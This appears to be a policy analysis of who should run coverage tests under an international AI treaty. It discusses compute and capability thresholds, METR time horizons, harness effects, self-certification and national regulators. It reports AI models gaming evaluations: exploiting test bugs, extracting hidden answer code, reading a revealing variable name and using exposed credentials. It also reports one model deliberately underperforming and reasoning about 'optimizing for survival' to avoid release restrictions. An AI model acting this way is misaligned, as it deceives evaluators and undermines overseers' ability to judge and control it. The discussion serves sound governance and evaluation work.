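# Who should test whether an AI model falls under an international treaty

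## What a treaty coverage test decides

An international treaty on artificial intelligence (AI) could impose duties only for the most capable AI models. A state that joined might have to make sure that companies on its territory guard such a model against theft, for instance, or pause its development until inspectors have examined it. Someone first has to decide which models these duties apply to. This is the coverage decision, and a model that falls under the treaty is a covered model. If the coverage decision is lax, even a treaty with strict duties restricts very little, because companies can't breach duties that don't apply to their models.

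No international treaty of this kind was in force at the start of December 2026, although domestic rules already sort models in a similar way, including a United States order on "covered frontier models" and the European Union's AI Act. Britain wants to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to win agreement on common safeguards, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2 December 2026). One of the four safeguards in the proposed "Manchester Compact" would let independent experts assess how well companies manage the risks of their models, as IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reported, and Britain hopes for agreement at the leaders' summit in November 2027. American support is doubtful. President Donald Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the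 technology, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that his November understanding with China's president, Xi Jinping, on military uses of AI appears in no written statement from their talks. Current testing methods are therefore the best guide to how a coverage test would work.

### Compute or tested capability

Most proposals for AI treaties would cover models whose training compute exceeds a threshold. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). In their review of the proposals, *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) found thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. The EU AI Act uses 10²⁵. Compute is a convenient measure because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable, outsiders can monitor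 the concentrated supply chain for chips, and developers can estimate a model's compute before training starts.

Compute is an input to training, and as algorithms improve, developers need less of it to reach the same level of ability. Under a fixed threshold, increasingly capable models therefore escape coverage. Proposals try to deal with this by revising the threshold periodically, and some researchers whom Scholefield and colleagues cite would do so every couple of months. Models also gain ability from further training after the main run and from the compute they use while answering, and researchers disagree about whether a threshold should count either. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) studied how states could check on each other, using the compute of the main training run as a proxy for risk. They chose it partly because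 the field understands AI safety too poorly to verify anything more ambitious, and they expected that agreements might later have to deal with further training and the compute used while answering.

A treaty could instead define covered models by what they can do. Capability evaluations test this, for example by checking whether a model can complete a simulated cyberattack. The treaty's duties would then apply to models with dangerous capabilities, and the threshold would not have to change when algorithms improve. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed something similar in autumn 2026, with shared standards based on "capability thresholds" measured mainly by perplexity (how well a model predicts text) alongside other evaluations.

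There are two serious objections to using capability tests to decide coverage. The first is that a capability test needs a model to test, whereas a compute threshold can apply before anyone has built one. A treaty meant to prevent certain models from being built would have to use compute, or a forecast of capability, at least as a first filter. The second is that evaluations are still immature. Scholefield and colleagues point out that changing the prompt can shift results a good deal, and they cite the view of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. A coverage decision requires less than that, since it only has to place a model above or below a line. Scholefield and colleagues also report the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, while a model that passes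 may still be harmless in practice. On that view, a capability test would mostly err by covering too many models.

But Righetti's argument holds only if the testers got the model to show its full ability. Doing so is called elicitation, and it can involve better prompts, extra tools or further training. Much of it happens in the harness, the software that controls the model's tools, memory and number of attempts during a test. Some of it may also require the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who holds the weights can run, alter and copy the model, so developers guard them closely and a foreign tester's request for them is sensitive.

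### The powers inside "authority to test"

To say that some body "has authority to test" a model leaves a lot open. At least six powers are involved, and a treaty could give each to someone different:

- Requiring notification means deciding when a developer must report a model and make it available. A body without this power tests only the models that it hears about.
- Choosing the test covers the tasks, the harness and the scoring rule.
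- Running the test means operating the model, including the elicitation.
- Reading the raw results means seeing the full record of each attempt, where a summary score might hide a broken test or a model that held back.
- Ruling on coverage turns the results into a legal status.
- Reviewing the ruling means hearing a challenge to it, with the power to order a new test or reverse the outcome.

Choosing the test may matter more than running it. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capability index, on which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* shows that on software engineering alone, Astra scores 164 and Fable 5.1 scores 167. With the same models and no testing errors, a treaty threshold of 165 would cover only OpenAI's model if it used the overall index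 and only Anthropic's if it used the software index.

Current practice already splits these powers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in the summer of 2026. METR chose its own tests and ran them through an API, an interface that let it send requests to the model while the weights stayed with OpenAI. It could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. However, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published summary. In that summary, METR (2026) states that the review changed none of its conclusions. It adds that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and that the public should not mistake the exercise for formal oversight. OpenAI made the ruling itself, and in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) it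 rated the model "High" for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk, and below "High" for AI self-improvement, under a framework it had written.

METR later studied how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, and Anthropic redacted some of the findings that had most informed METR's conclusions about risk. METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that, from her reading of the study and Anthropic's safety policy, the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have "already been crossed". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Her reading has no force under the policy, because Anthropic decides how to apply it. A treaty that gave outsiders access but left the ruling with the developer would create the same arrangement between states, in which outsiders could disagree with a ruling but not change it.

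Four candidates could hold some or all of these powers. Under self-certification, the developer tests its own model and declares whether the treaty covers it. A national testing institute, such as AISI or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tests models for its government. By October 2026 the American institute had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which appears in AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). Under reciprocal testing, two rival states test each other's models on equal terms. A dedicated international body would test models from every member state, and its staff would answer to the treaty's members jointly.

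### One model, three time horizons

Suppose a treaty covered every model with a 50% time horizon above 24 hours. METR introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task, in the time a human expert needs, at which a model succeeds half the time. (It does not describe how long the model itself works, which is usually much less.)

METR first times skilled people on most of its tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs the model six times on each task and marks every run as a success or a failure. Finally it fits a curve that relates the chance of success, p, to the human time for the task, t. In simplified form the curve is

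p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and p is one half. Everything rests on the successes and failures that go in, and with GPT-5.6 Sol METR could not settle what those were.

METR detected frequent cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol, at a higher rate than in any other public model it had evaluated on the same harness. METR counts a run as cheating when the model improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR fitted the curve in three ways.

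| How METR scored the cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Covered at a 24-hour line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Left out | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given | Yes |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement, but a treaty body would still have to pick one, and its choice would decide whether the model is covered. The highest figure is 24 times the lowest. The horizon of leading models had been doubling about every four months, so that gap amounts to roughly a year and a half of progress.

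The right scoring rule depends on the purpose of the treaty. If the treaty is about models that could do long stretches of engineering or research unaided, a stolen answer is little evidence of that ability, and the run should probably count as a failure. If it is about cyberattacks, a model that breaks into its own test environment has demonstrated part of the ability in question, so counting the run as a failure seems wrong. Leaving the runs out avoids the choice, but it left METR without data on several of the long tasks that carried the most information, which made its interval extremely wide. Negotiators would do better to set the scoring rule in the treaty than to leave it to a laboratory that is already testing a particular model.

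They would also have to say how to handle uncertainty. If the treaty covered any model whose confidence interval reached above 24 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be covered under all three scorings. If the whole interval had to lie above 24 hours, the model would not be covered when METR counted cheating as failure or excluded the runs with cheating. The choice between these rules determines whether the developer or everyone else bears the risk of a poor measurement.

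METR instead relied on the long-term trend and benchmark scores shared by OpenAI, and judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. That was probably sensible, but it is an awkward legal basis for a coverage decision, since a state that lost could fairly object that the tester had set aside its own test and relied on the developer's figures.

Part of the difficulty was that the imaginary line, at 24 hours, lay beyond what the test could measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update for METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), which added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue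 on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks in the new set that take a person about a working week, according to a second-hand account in Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. If that is right, the best models have already passed 24 hours, and a treaty line drawn there would now cover models that its drafters may have thought were years away.

Smaller choices also matter for models near the threshold. In March 2026 METR (2026) described a modelling mistake that had inflated the time horizons of recent models. Correcting it lowered them by up to 20%, enough to take a model from 28 hours to about 22. The kind of task matters far more. A January post by METR (2026) put time horizons for visual computer use 40 to 100 times lower than those for software. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reported that in October, on the company's own research work, its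 agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Those figures pool many uses of the agents, so they don't directly measure GPT-6 Astra, but a treaty test based on tasks like these would find no model near 24 hours.

### One model, two harnesses

Whether a treaty covers a model can depend on the harness, the software that the tester uses to run the model through a test. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small turn-based games that come without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the benchmark's makers tested it in two harnesses, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives both results. The model's best score was 62.7% in the Standard harness, where it carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep.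 It reached 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. If a treaty covered models that score above 80%, it would cover Astra only if the tester used the Provider Adapter harness.

The harness mattered more than the model's reasoning effort. In the Standard harness, the score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on the reasoning effort setting. In the Provider Adapter, it never fell below 96.7%, even with reasoning switched off, and the best run cost less than the best run in the Standard harness. Training compute was the same in every run, so a compute threshold can miss large differences in performance. The results also show that the model's capability has no single value for a tester to measure.

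ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a like-for-like comparison, because every developer's model gets the same minimal interface. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that the harness caused GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores. ARC Prize now publishes both figures, which works well for a leaderboard, but a coverage decision needs one figure. For a treaty about danger, the higher one seems the better choice, since a capable user, or the developer itself, would use the model with its best tools. But each developer would then get a different test, built around features that its own engineers designed and understand best. OpenAI had every reason to point out the missing settings while a higher score was good publicity, but a developer would have reason to keep quiet about such settings if a treaty put duties on high scorers.

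Scores from different harnesses also aren't directly comparable. A comparison that spread after the launch put Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only the lower figure came from the Standard harness. In *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW admits that its own coverage had made the same mistake. Two governments in a dispute could deliberately make the same kind of misleading comparison.

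Developers and users can also improve a harness after the ruling. A model that scored below the threshold in June might exceed it in September, with the same weights, because someone wrote better software around it. A treaty that covers models by tested capability must therefore specify which harness counts and when a new one justifies retesting.

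## Developers certifying their own models

A developer usually knows which harness suits its model best, because its own engineers often built both. Self-certification would use that knowledge, and it is roughly how the leading companies rate their models today.

### Why the developer is well placed

The developer holds the weights, so it can test versions of a model that outsiders rarely get. OpenAI trains its models to refuse many dangerous requests in biology, so a test of the ordinary model may record refusals and miss what the model is able to answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) therefore includes scores on the most sensitive biology tests from a "helpful-only" version, which answers such requests. Outsiders can test a helpful-only version only if the developer gives them access, as OpenAI did for SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks.

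The developer also sees a model's abilities first. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a level called Critical, above High. A model reaches it in cybersecurity if, with no human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems. It also reaches it if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets, given only a broad goal. On 7 August 2026, while its model Astra was still in development, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It had reached that view only the night before, and it paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. On 1 September it rated the model Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026). Two days later it began releasing Astra, with the most advanced cyber functions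 open only to a group of testers. A tester that waited for the finished model would have missed most of the four weeks between the first announcement and the release.

Test results can also depend on elicitation, the way testers draw out a model's abilities. OpenAI's experts set Astra to attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They gave it source code, web access and up to 64 subagents, but no ideas about where to look. After 29 hours it had a working attack on the browser, but on a build that lacked some of the usual protections, and it needed another 12 hours to make the attack work on the official release. It successfully attacked the operating system in less than 12 hours. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, also examined Astra before release and got a different result. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86 of 226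 challenges on real software and hardware, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not successfully attack any fully hardened target.

If Irregular's tests had been the only evidence, Astra might well have stayed at High. The two sets of tests used different targets, and Irregular's environments had no public internet access, so the gap may be weak evidence of either team's skill. It is still a counterexample to the assumption that outsiders will always find more. However, OpenAI withheld the product names and attack details, which is sensible while the flaws remain unfixed but leaves the public to take the decisive result on trust.

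The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI companies, gives the fullest defence of leaving the main assessment with developers. It holds that outside assessments "complement – but do not replace" a company's own safety processes. It argues that internal teams know their systems deeply, that few outside organisations can do the work rigorously and securely, and that outside results are hard to compare without common technical standards. The Forum would let developers decide when to bring in outsiders and how deep their assessments go, and would give outsiders only the minimum information necessary, to protect training data and weights. The Forum was describing voluntary company practice, not regulatory compliance, but the same reasons apply to self-certification under a treaty. Secrecy probably matters more between rival states than between a company and its contractor.

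Some people with less at stake also see advantages in letting AI companies develop evaluations. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues list high expertise and low cost as the advantages, and conflict of interest and weaker oversight as the drawbacks. They add that interpreting a result can require detailed knowledge of how the test was built. An outside judge who sees only the score may misread it.

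### From test to penalty

OpenAI's rating of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, shows how the early steps work. For its internal tests, OpenAI studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and concluded that each had required finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from beginning to end, and operating consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid detection. It then matched a benchmark to each skill. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the three benchmarks as a set of professional-level hacking puzzles, a test on real flaws in web applications, and a "Cyber Range" of full attacks on an imitation network.

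OpenAI then compared the results with what it calls canary thresholds, scores it had set to signal that a model might be dangerous without proving it. GPT-5.3-Codex matched its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on the puzzles, but scored 90% on web flaws, up from 87%, and completed 80% of the Cyber Range scenarios, up from 53%. It was the first model to pass all the canary thresholds. OpenAI considers passing them necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, since none of the tests includes defenders who might interrupt the attack. For earlier models, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group and leadership had reviewed such results and decided against High.

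The declaration that followed was less clear than a treaty would need. OpenAI treated the model as High because it could not rule High out. Fortune (2026) reported that chief executive Sam Altman described it on X as the first model that "hits 'high'", while the company wrote in its blog post that it lacked "definitive evidence". Irregular's *Model Evaluation* called the rating "a conservative deployment posture", and the model had not succeeded in any of Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios. It hardly matters for a product launch whether a developerLocates the model above the line or only can't show that it is below. A treaty declaration form should require the developer to say which of the two it is claiming.

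OpenAI's precaution resembles the rule that a treaty covers any model whose confidence interval reaches above the threshold. Anthropic resolved a similar doubt the other way that same month. On 10 February, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its AI R&D-4 threshold, which concerns the automation of AI research, but admitted that confidently ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway. Two companies that are about equally uncertain can therefore reach opposite results, one "High" and the other "not crossed". If developers certify their own models, the treaty has to set the same burden of proof for all of them.

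After the declaration, the developer would keep the exact version of the model, the harness, the elicitation attempts and the full transcript of every run, including any that it excluded, so that someone else could check its work. Scores alone can mislead. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, the model had to identify which of five proteins bind to a target, without being told how many did. OpenAI found from the transcripts that some versions of its models had worked out that only one did, because a variable name in the test environment contained "single_true". In the Cyber Range, GPT-5.3-Codex found passwords and keys in a logging service that the designers had left exposed. OpenAI fixed the fault and ran the model again. An auditor would want the runs from before and after such a repair.

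The Forum recommends that auditors concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. If a developer reports that its model falls just below a threshold, the auditor reruns those tests. This takes time, compute, exact documentation and a nearly identical version of the model. A model's answers also vary from run to run, so a small difference between the developer's score and the auditor's proves little.

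The last step is a penalty for a false declaration. Suppose that escaping coverage is worth G to the developer, that an audit exposes a false declaration with probability q, and that the penalty is F. Lying stops paying when

q × F > G

If audits expose one false declaration in five, the penalty must exceed five times the developer's gain to deter lying. Delaying a leading model might cost a company billions of dollars, and perhaps no government would be willing to impose a fine five times that size. Losing the right to self-certify may be a more credible threat.

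A developer can also declare a wrong result without lying. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing or taking the best of several attempts, though it thought the risk of substantially underestimating the model's capabilities was low. A model can also underperform deliberately. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes did this on science questions, and documented cases in which it reasoned about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its release. A penalty that requires proof of the developer's intent would not cover these errors, so the treaty would also have to penalize careless testing and define careful testing.

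### What Anthropic's biological levels mean

Anthropic divides the danger from chemical and biological weapons into two levels. According to *CB Threat Models*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's policy, a model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known type of weapon with catastrophic potential. CB-2 concerns novel weapons, and since May 2026 a model reaches it only if it could replace world-leading specialists throughout such a weapon's development, according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* from ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' terms.

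Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 puts the model at CB-1 but not CB-2. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic says the model also does not meet its higher autonomy threshold, which a model would reach by replacing large groups of elite researchers or greatly accelerating their work.

Anthropic bases many of its ratings on earlier ones. It presents the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 as less capable than Opus 5.5 on most tests, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 starts from the finding that the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. Comparison saves a lot of testing, but if the company misjudged the reference model, the error carries over to every model rated against it.

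Anthropic made these rulings itself, although outsiders have tested some of its conclusions. In June, Anthropic reported that METR's tests of Claude Mythos 5 were consistent with the company's view that the model was still well below Anthropic's human engineers in AI research.

### Thresholds that move

A developer that sets its own thresholds can also change them. Two weeks after the difficult ruling on Opus 4.6, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets its thresholds and the safeguards they trigger, with a rewritten version 3.0. The new policy introduced safety roadmaps and "Risk Reports" that quantify the risk from all of the company's deployed models. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had also dropped its pledge to pause development when safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In April,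 Anthropic added that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, which is a much weaker commitment than a requirement to pause.

That is a serious objection to relying on company policies, but a weaker one to self-certification under a treaty. The most criticized part of the rewrite changed what Anthropic must do about a dangerous model, and a treaty would set those duties for every developer. States would also set the threshold, and the company would only apply it.

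Developers still have choices to make when they apply a threshold, as Anthropic's later revisions show. The February text described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". This could mean that AI had doubled the pace of progress, or only the productivity of researchers, which might happen much earlier. In April Anthropic settled on the pace of progress. In May it reworded CB-2, which had previously referred to help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". In its list of policy versions, Anthropic writes that the update "revises" the threshold. According to ConductAtlas, however, the company described the change as a clarification in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, which came out two days after the new wording took effect.

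The wording of a threshold can matter a great deal. In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, while warning that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It is unclear whether the earlier wording would have covered Mythos 5, but a foreign government would certainly ask. A treaty that lets developers certify their own models should therefore give somebody else the power to interpret the threshold.

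The tests change too, often for good reasons. When it assessed Astra, OpenAI retired the puzzles and the web-flaw benchmark that had supported its High rating for GPT-5.3-Codex, because newer models were close to the maximum score. It also replaced two of its tests for Critical biological ability with three new ones, and set provisional pass marks after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra scored zero on one retired test, which had a pass mark of 30%, and also missed the marks on the new tests, so the switch did not affect its rating. Writing the old tests permanently into a treaty would be worse, since models would soon reach the maximum scores or learn the tests' quirks. But somebody other than the developer could approve each replacement before the developer sees how its new model scores.

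### Which outside checks could overturn a rating

Companies and governments are now adding outside checks to these self-assessments. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. Yearly audits are slow for this purpose, since OpenAI went from its first model rated High in cybersecurity to its first rated Critical in seven months. An auditor who reported a wrong rating also could not change it without a separate power to reclassify the model.

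President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press and Forbes reported that month. The accord is voluntary, so a company that kept a disputed rating would break no law. An auditor of internal controls would also tend to check whether the company had followed its own procedure, and a company can do that and still wrongly judge whether the treaty covers its model.

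Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, and Anthropic committed to the idea. Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it, the news agency ANI reported. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst, told The Indian Express that the proposal would give evaluators the same access as employees while a model is in development, enough to test whether it had crossed agreed thresholds. That would remove much of the developer's head start and let evaluators see failed runs that are never published. Access alone would not let evaluators decide whether the treaty applies. The arrangement is a pledge, and a company would have to agree in advance to accept a finding it disliked.

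Anthropic has one further internal check. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, has been able to request an outside review of the Risk Reports, and it must approve the reviewers Anthropic selects. The change did not give the Trust or the reviewers authority over the ratings.

The voluntary record is partly encouraging, because OpenAI gave Astra its highest cyber rating and accepted delays. But OpenAI also decided for itself that its safeguards were good enough for release. Under a treaty, foreign inspectors might make that decision for any model with the same rating, so developers would be much more tempted to rate their models just below the threshold. Regulators have faced this problem before with aircraft makers that did much of their own certification, including Boeing with the 737 MAX.

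A treaty could let developers run the tests and give an auditor or regulator the power to change the rating. This would keep most of the advantages of self-certification, because developers have the weights, early access to the model and skill at eliciting its capabilities, which all matter for running tests. They would lose only the final decision on the rating, but the auditor or regulator would need to see enough of the raw results to justify changing it.

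## National testing institutes and mutual recognition

The regulator could be the developer's government. Each state in the treaty would rule on the models that companies build in its territory, usually after tests by a national testing institute. Under mutual recognition, the other states would accept the ruling without repeating the tests. States already do something similar with aircraft certificates, and a treaty that relied on mutual recognition would not have to wait for a new organisation.

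### What governments can already do

The state with jurisdiction over a developer can act without a vote among states, using powers that a treaty body would have to negotiate for. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The government then worked with Anthropic to strengthen security before the models returned, as Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reports.

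Governments can also keep the secrets that some tests depend on. A serious test of hacking ability may use unpublished software flaws, and a test of biological ability may use details that should not be published. Scholefield and colleagues cite a proposal in which private auditors would run the tests that need only an ordinary user's access, and public auditors with security clearances would run those that involve critical risks and access to the model's internals. Testing by a home regulator also keeps the developer's trade secrets in the country. An international body that examined the leading companies would probably leak some of what it learned, through its staff or through theft of its data, and rival states might join it to get that information.

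Finally, Britain, the United States, Japan, Singapore, France, Canada and the EU each already had a testing institute, or something close to one, by early 2025. By then, the British and American institutes had jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

### Two treaties built on national regulators

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states rather than companies or models. A state would pass if its laws contained the international standards and its regulator could reliably enforce them. The enforcement criterion follows the practice of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body against money laundering, which assesses whether a country has the right laws and whether its system achieves 11 defined outcomes.

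In the version Trager and colleagues sketch, the national regulator would license the development and release of any model trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold. It would also license data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips and companies that train models above some amount of compute. Data centres could not sell computing power to unlicensed companies. The developer or a third party would evaluate each model, and the regulator would control its release. The international organisation would therefore judge whether the United States can be trusted to rule on GPT-6 Astra, rather than ruling on the model itself.

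Certified states would enforce the system through trade restrictions. They would refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified states, and could refuse to export advanced chips to them. Trager and colleagues suggest making these restrictions a condition of certification, so that a state which fails to enforce them risks losing its own certificate. This addresses a common weakness of treaties, which is that punishing a violator also hurts the punisher, so each member hopes another will do it. If the restrictions are already in every member's domestic law, avoiding them takes political effort. Trager and colleagues admit that the arrangement is fragile, because the departure of one large market could lead others to leave.

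Aviation is the best evidence that mutual recognition can work. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits each state's oversight of its airlines and airports and reports the results. If the US aviation regulator finds that a country's oversight falls short of ICAO's standards, it can bar that country's airlines from the United States. China's aviation law recognises foreign airworthiness certificates if the requirements behind them meet or exceed ICAO's minimum. China guards its sovereignty carefully, but it accepts other regulators' verdicts on aircraft because governments have agreed on the minimum standard an aircraft must meet.

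AI has no such agreed minimum yet. Even if it did, certifying a regulator would not show that a particular ruling was right. The American aviation regulator is among the most capable in the world, and it still certified the 737 MAX. Trager and colleagues also deliberately exclude from their proposal AI that a state builds under its own direct authority for military or intelligence purposes, because they expect arms control to be slower and harder. A government could therefore take a model out of the treaty by moving the project into a ministry.

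Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional AI safety treaty under which a network of national AI safety institutes would set the compute threshold, revise it and decide how to count the compute. The institutes or other public bodies would test each model above the threshold during its development, with access to its inner workings, and could require the developer to argue in writing that the risks are acceptably low. If the institutes found the risk unacceptable, the states would have to make sure that development paused. The treaty would ideally cover military models too.

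This gives the institutes far more power than a certified regulator would have under the first plan, since a test result could stop a project. But the proposal has no rule for cases where the British institute finds a risk unacceptable and the American one does not. Its literature review touches on this problem, noting that an institute may be able to run the most intrusive tests only on models from its own jurisdiction, so the institutes would probably have to recognise each other's results.

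Both plans avoid some of the difficulty by using compute to decide which models they regulate. If honest regulators know how a model was trained and agree on what to count, they should arrive at similar FLOP counts, whereas honest testers may get different scores for the same model. Mutual recognition is therefore much easier under a compute threshold. It becomes hard when a treaty defines coverage by capability, or when a test result can trigger a pause.

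### The American order

The United States has made a national coverage decision based on capability. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, sets out the procedure in one short section.

The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a secret benchmarking process for "advanced cyber capabilities" and work out the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA collects signals intelligence and protects secret government networks, so it knows a good deal about real attacks. Its director decides whether a model qualifies after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other officials from the Department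 of War.

Developers take part voluntarily. A developer may ask the government whether a model still in development meets the definition. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. That limited release may come well before the public can use the model. This section of the order may not be read as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

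An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. According to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026), David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, called the cut to 30 days "a game changer" because companies could fit the review alongside their other work before release. Thirty days is roughly the time OpenAI took between its first public warning about Astra and the start of its release. That was enough for a team that already knew the model and had full access, but an outside team starting on the first day would have little time to spare.

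Sacks also wrote that the framework should apply only to "a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", and not to "incremental version numbers of existing models", but the order's text contains no such limit. This would be a poor rule for a treaty, because if a model counts only when it is much better than the one before, a developer could release ten small improvements in a row without triggering a review, even if the tenth model was far more dangerous than the first. A treaty needs a fixed threshold, or at least a fixed point of comparison.

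The order grants some of the powers that make up testing authority but omits others. Government agencies choose the test and the NSA's director rules on the result, but nobody has to notify them that a model exists. Nobody reviews the ruling, and the order gives companies no right they could enforce in court. The test covers only hacking, so a model with exceptional biological knowledge but ordinary cyber skills would fall outside the order. America's national testing institute, run by the Commerce Department, has no named role in the ruling. The order provides for consulting the Commerce Secretary on the framework, through the head of the institute's parent agency, but does not list any Commerce official among those the NSA's director must consult on a designation.

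The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that one official both sets the standard and applies it, with no technically competent outsider to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluation standards, while cleared federal agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities, and their contracts limit outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. This would probably make American rulings more accurate, but it would help foreign governments less, because they would still have to trust Americans with security clearances.

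### The framework since August

The administration finished the framework by its deadline but did not publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that on 3 August a White House official confirmed it was complete but would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would begin to use it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that companies at a White House meeting had agreed to the arrangement, while smaller developers and the public still did not know the thresholds or the list of trusted partners. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed among the unknowns which models it covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Whether they can share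 models matters for mutual recognition, because a foreign institute that cannot test American models cannot check American rulings.

The government does not appear to have publicly named any model as a covered frontier model. Astra seems the most likely candidate, since OpenAI rated it Critical for cybersecurity a month after the framework was complete, but no public record seems to show whether the NSA's director ruled on it. The best evidence of how the system works is therefore the informal reviews of the summer, before the framework existed.

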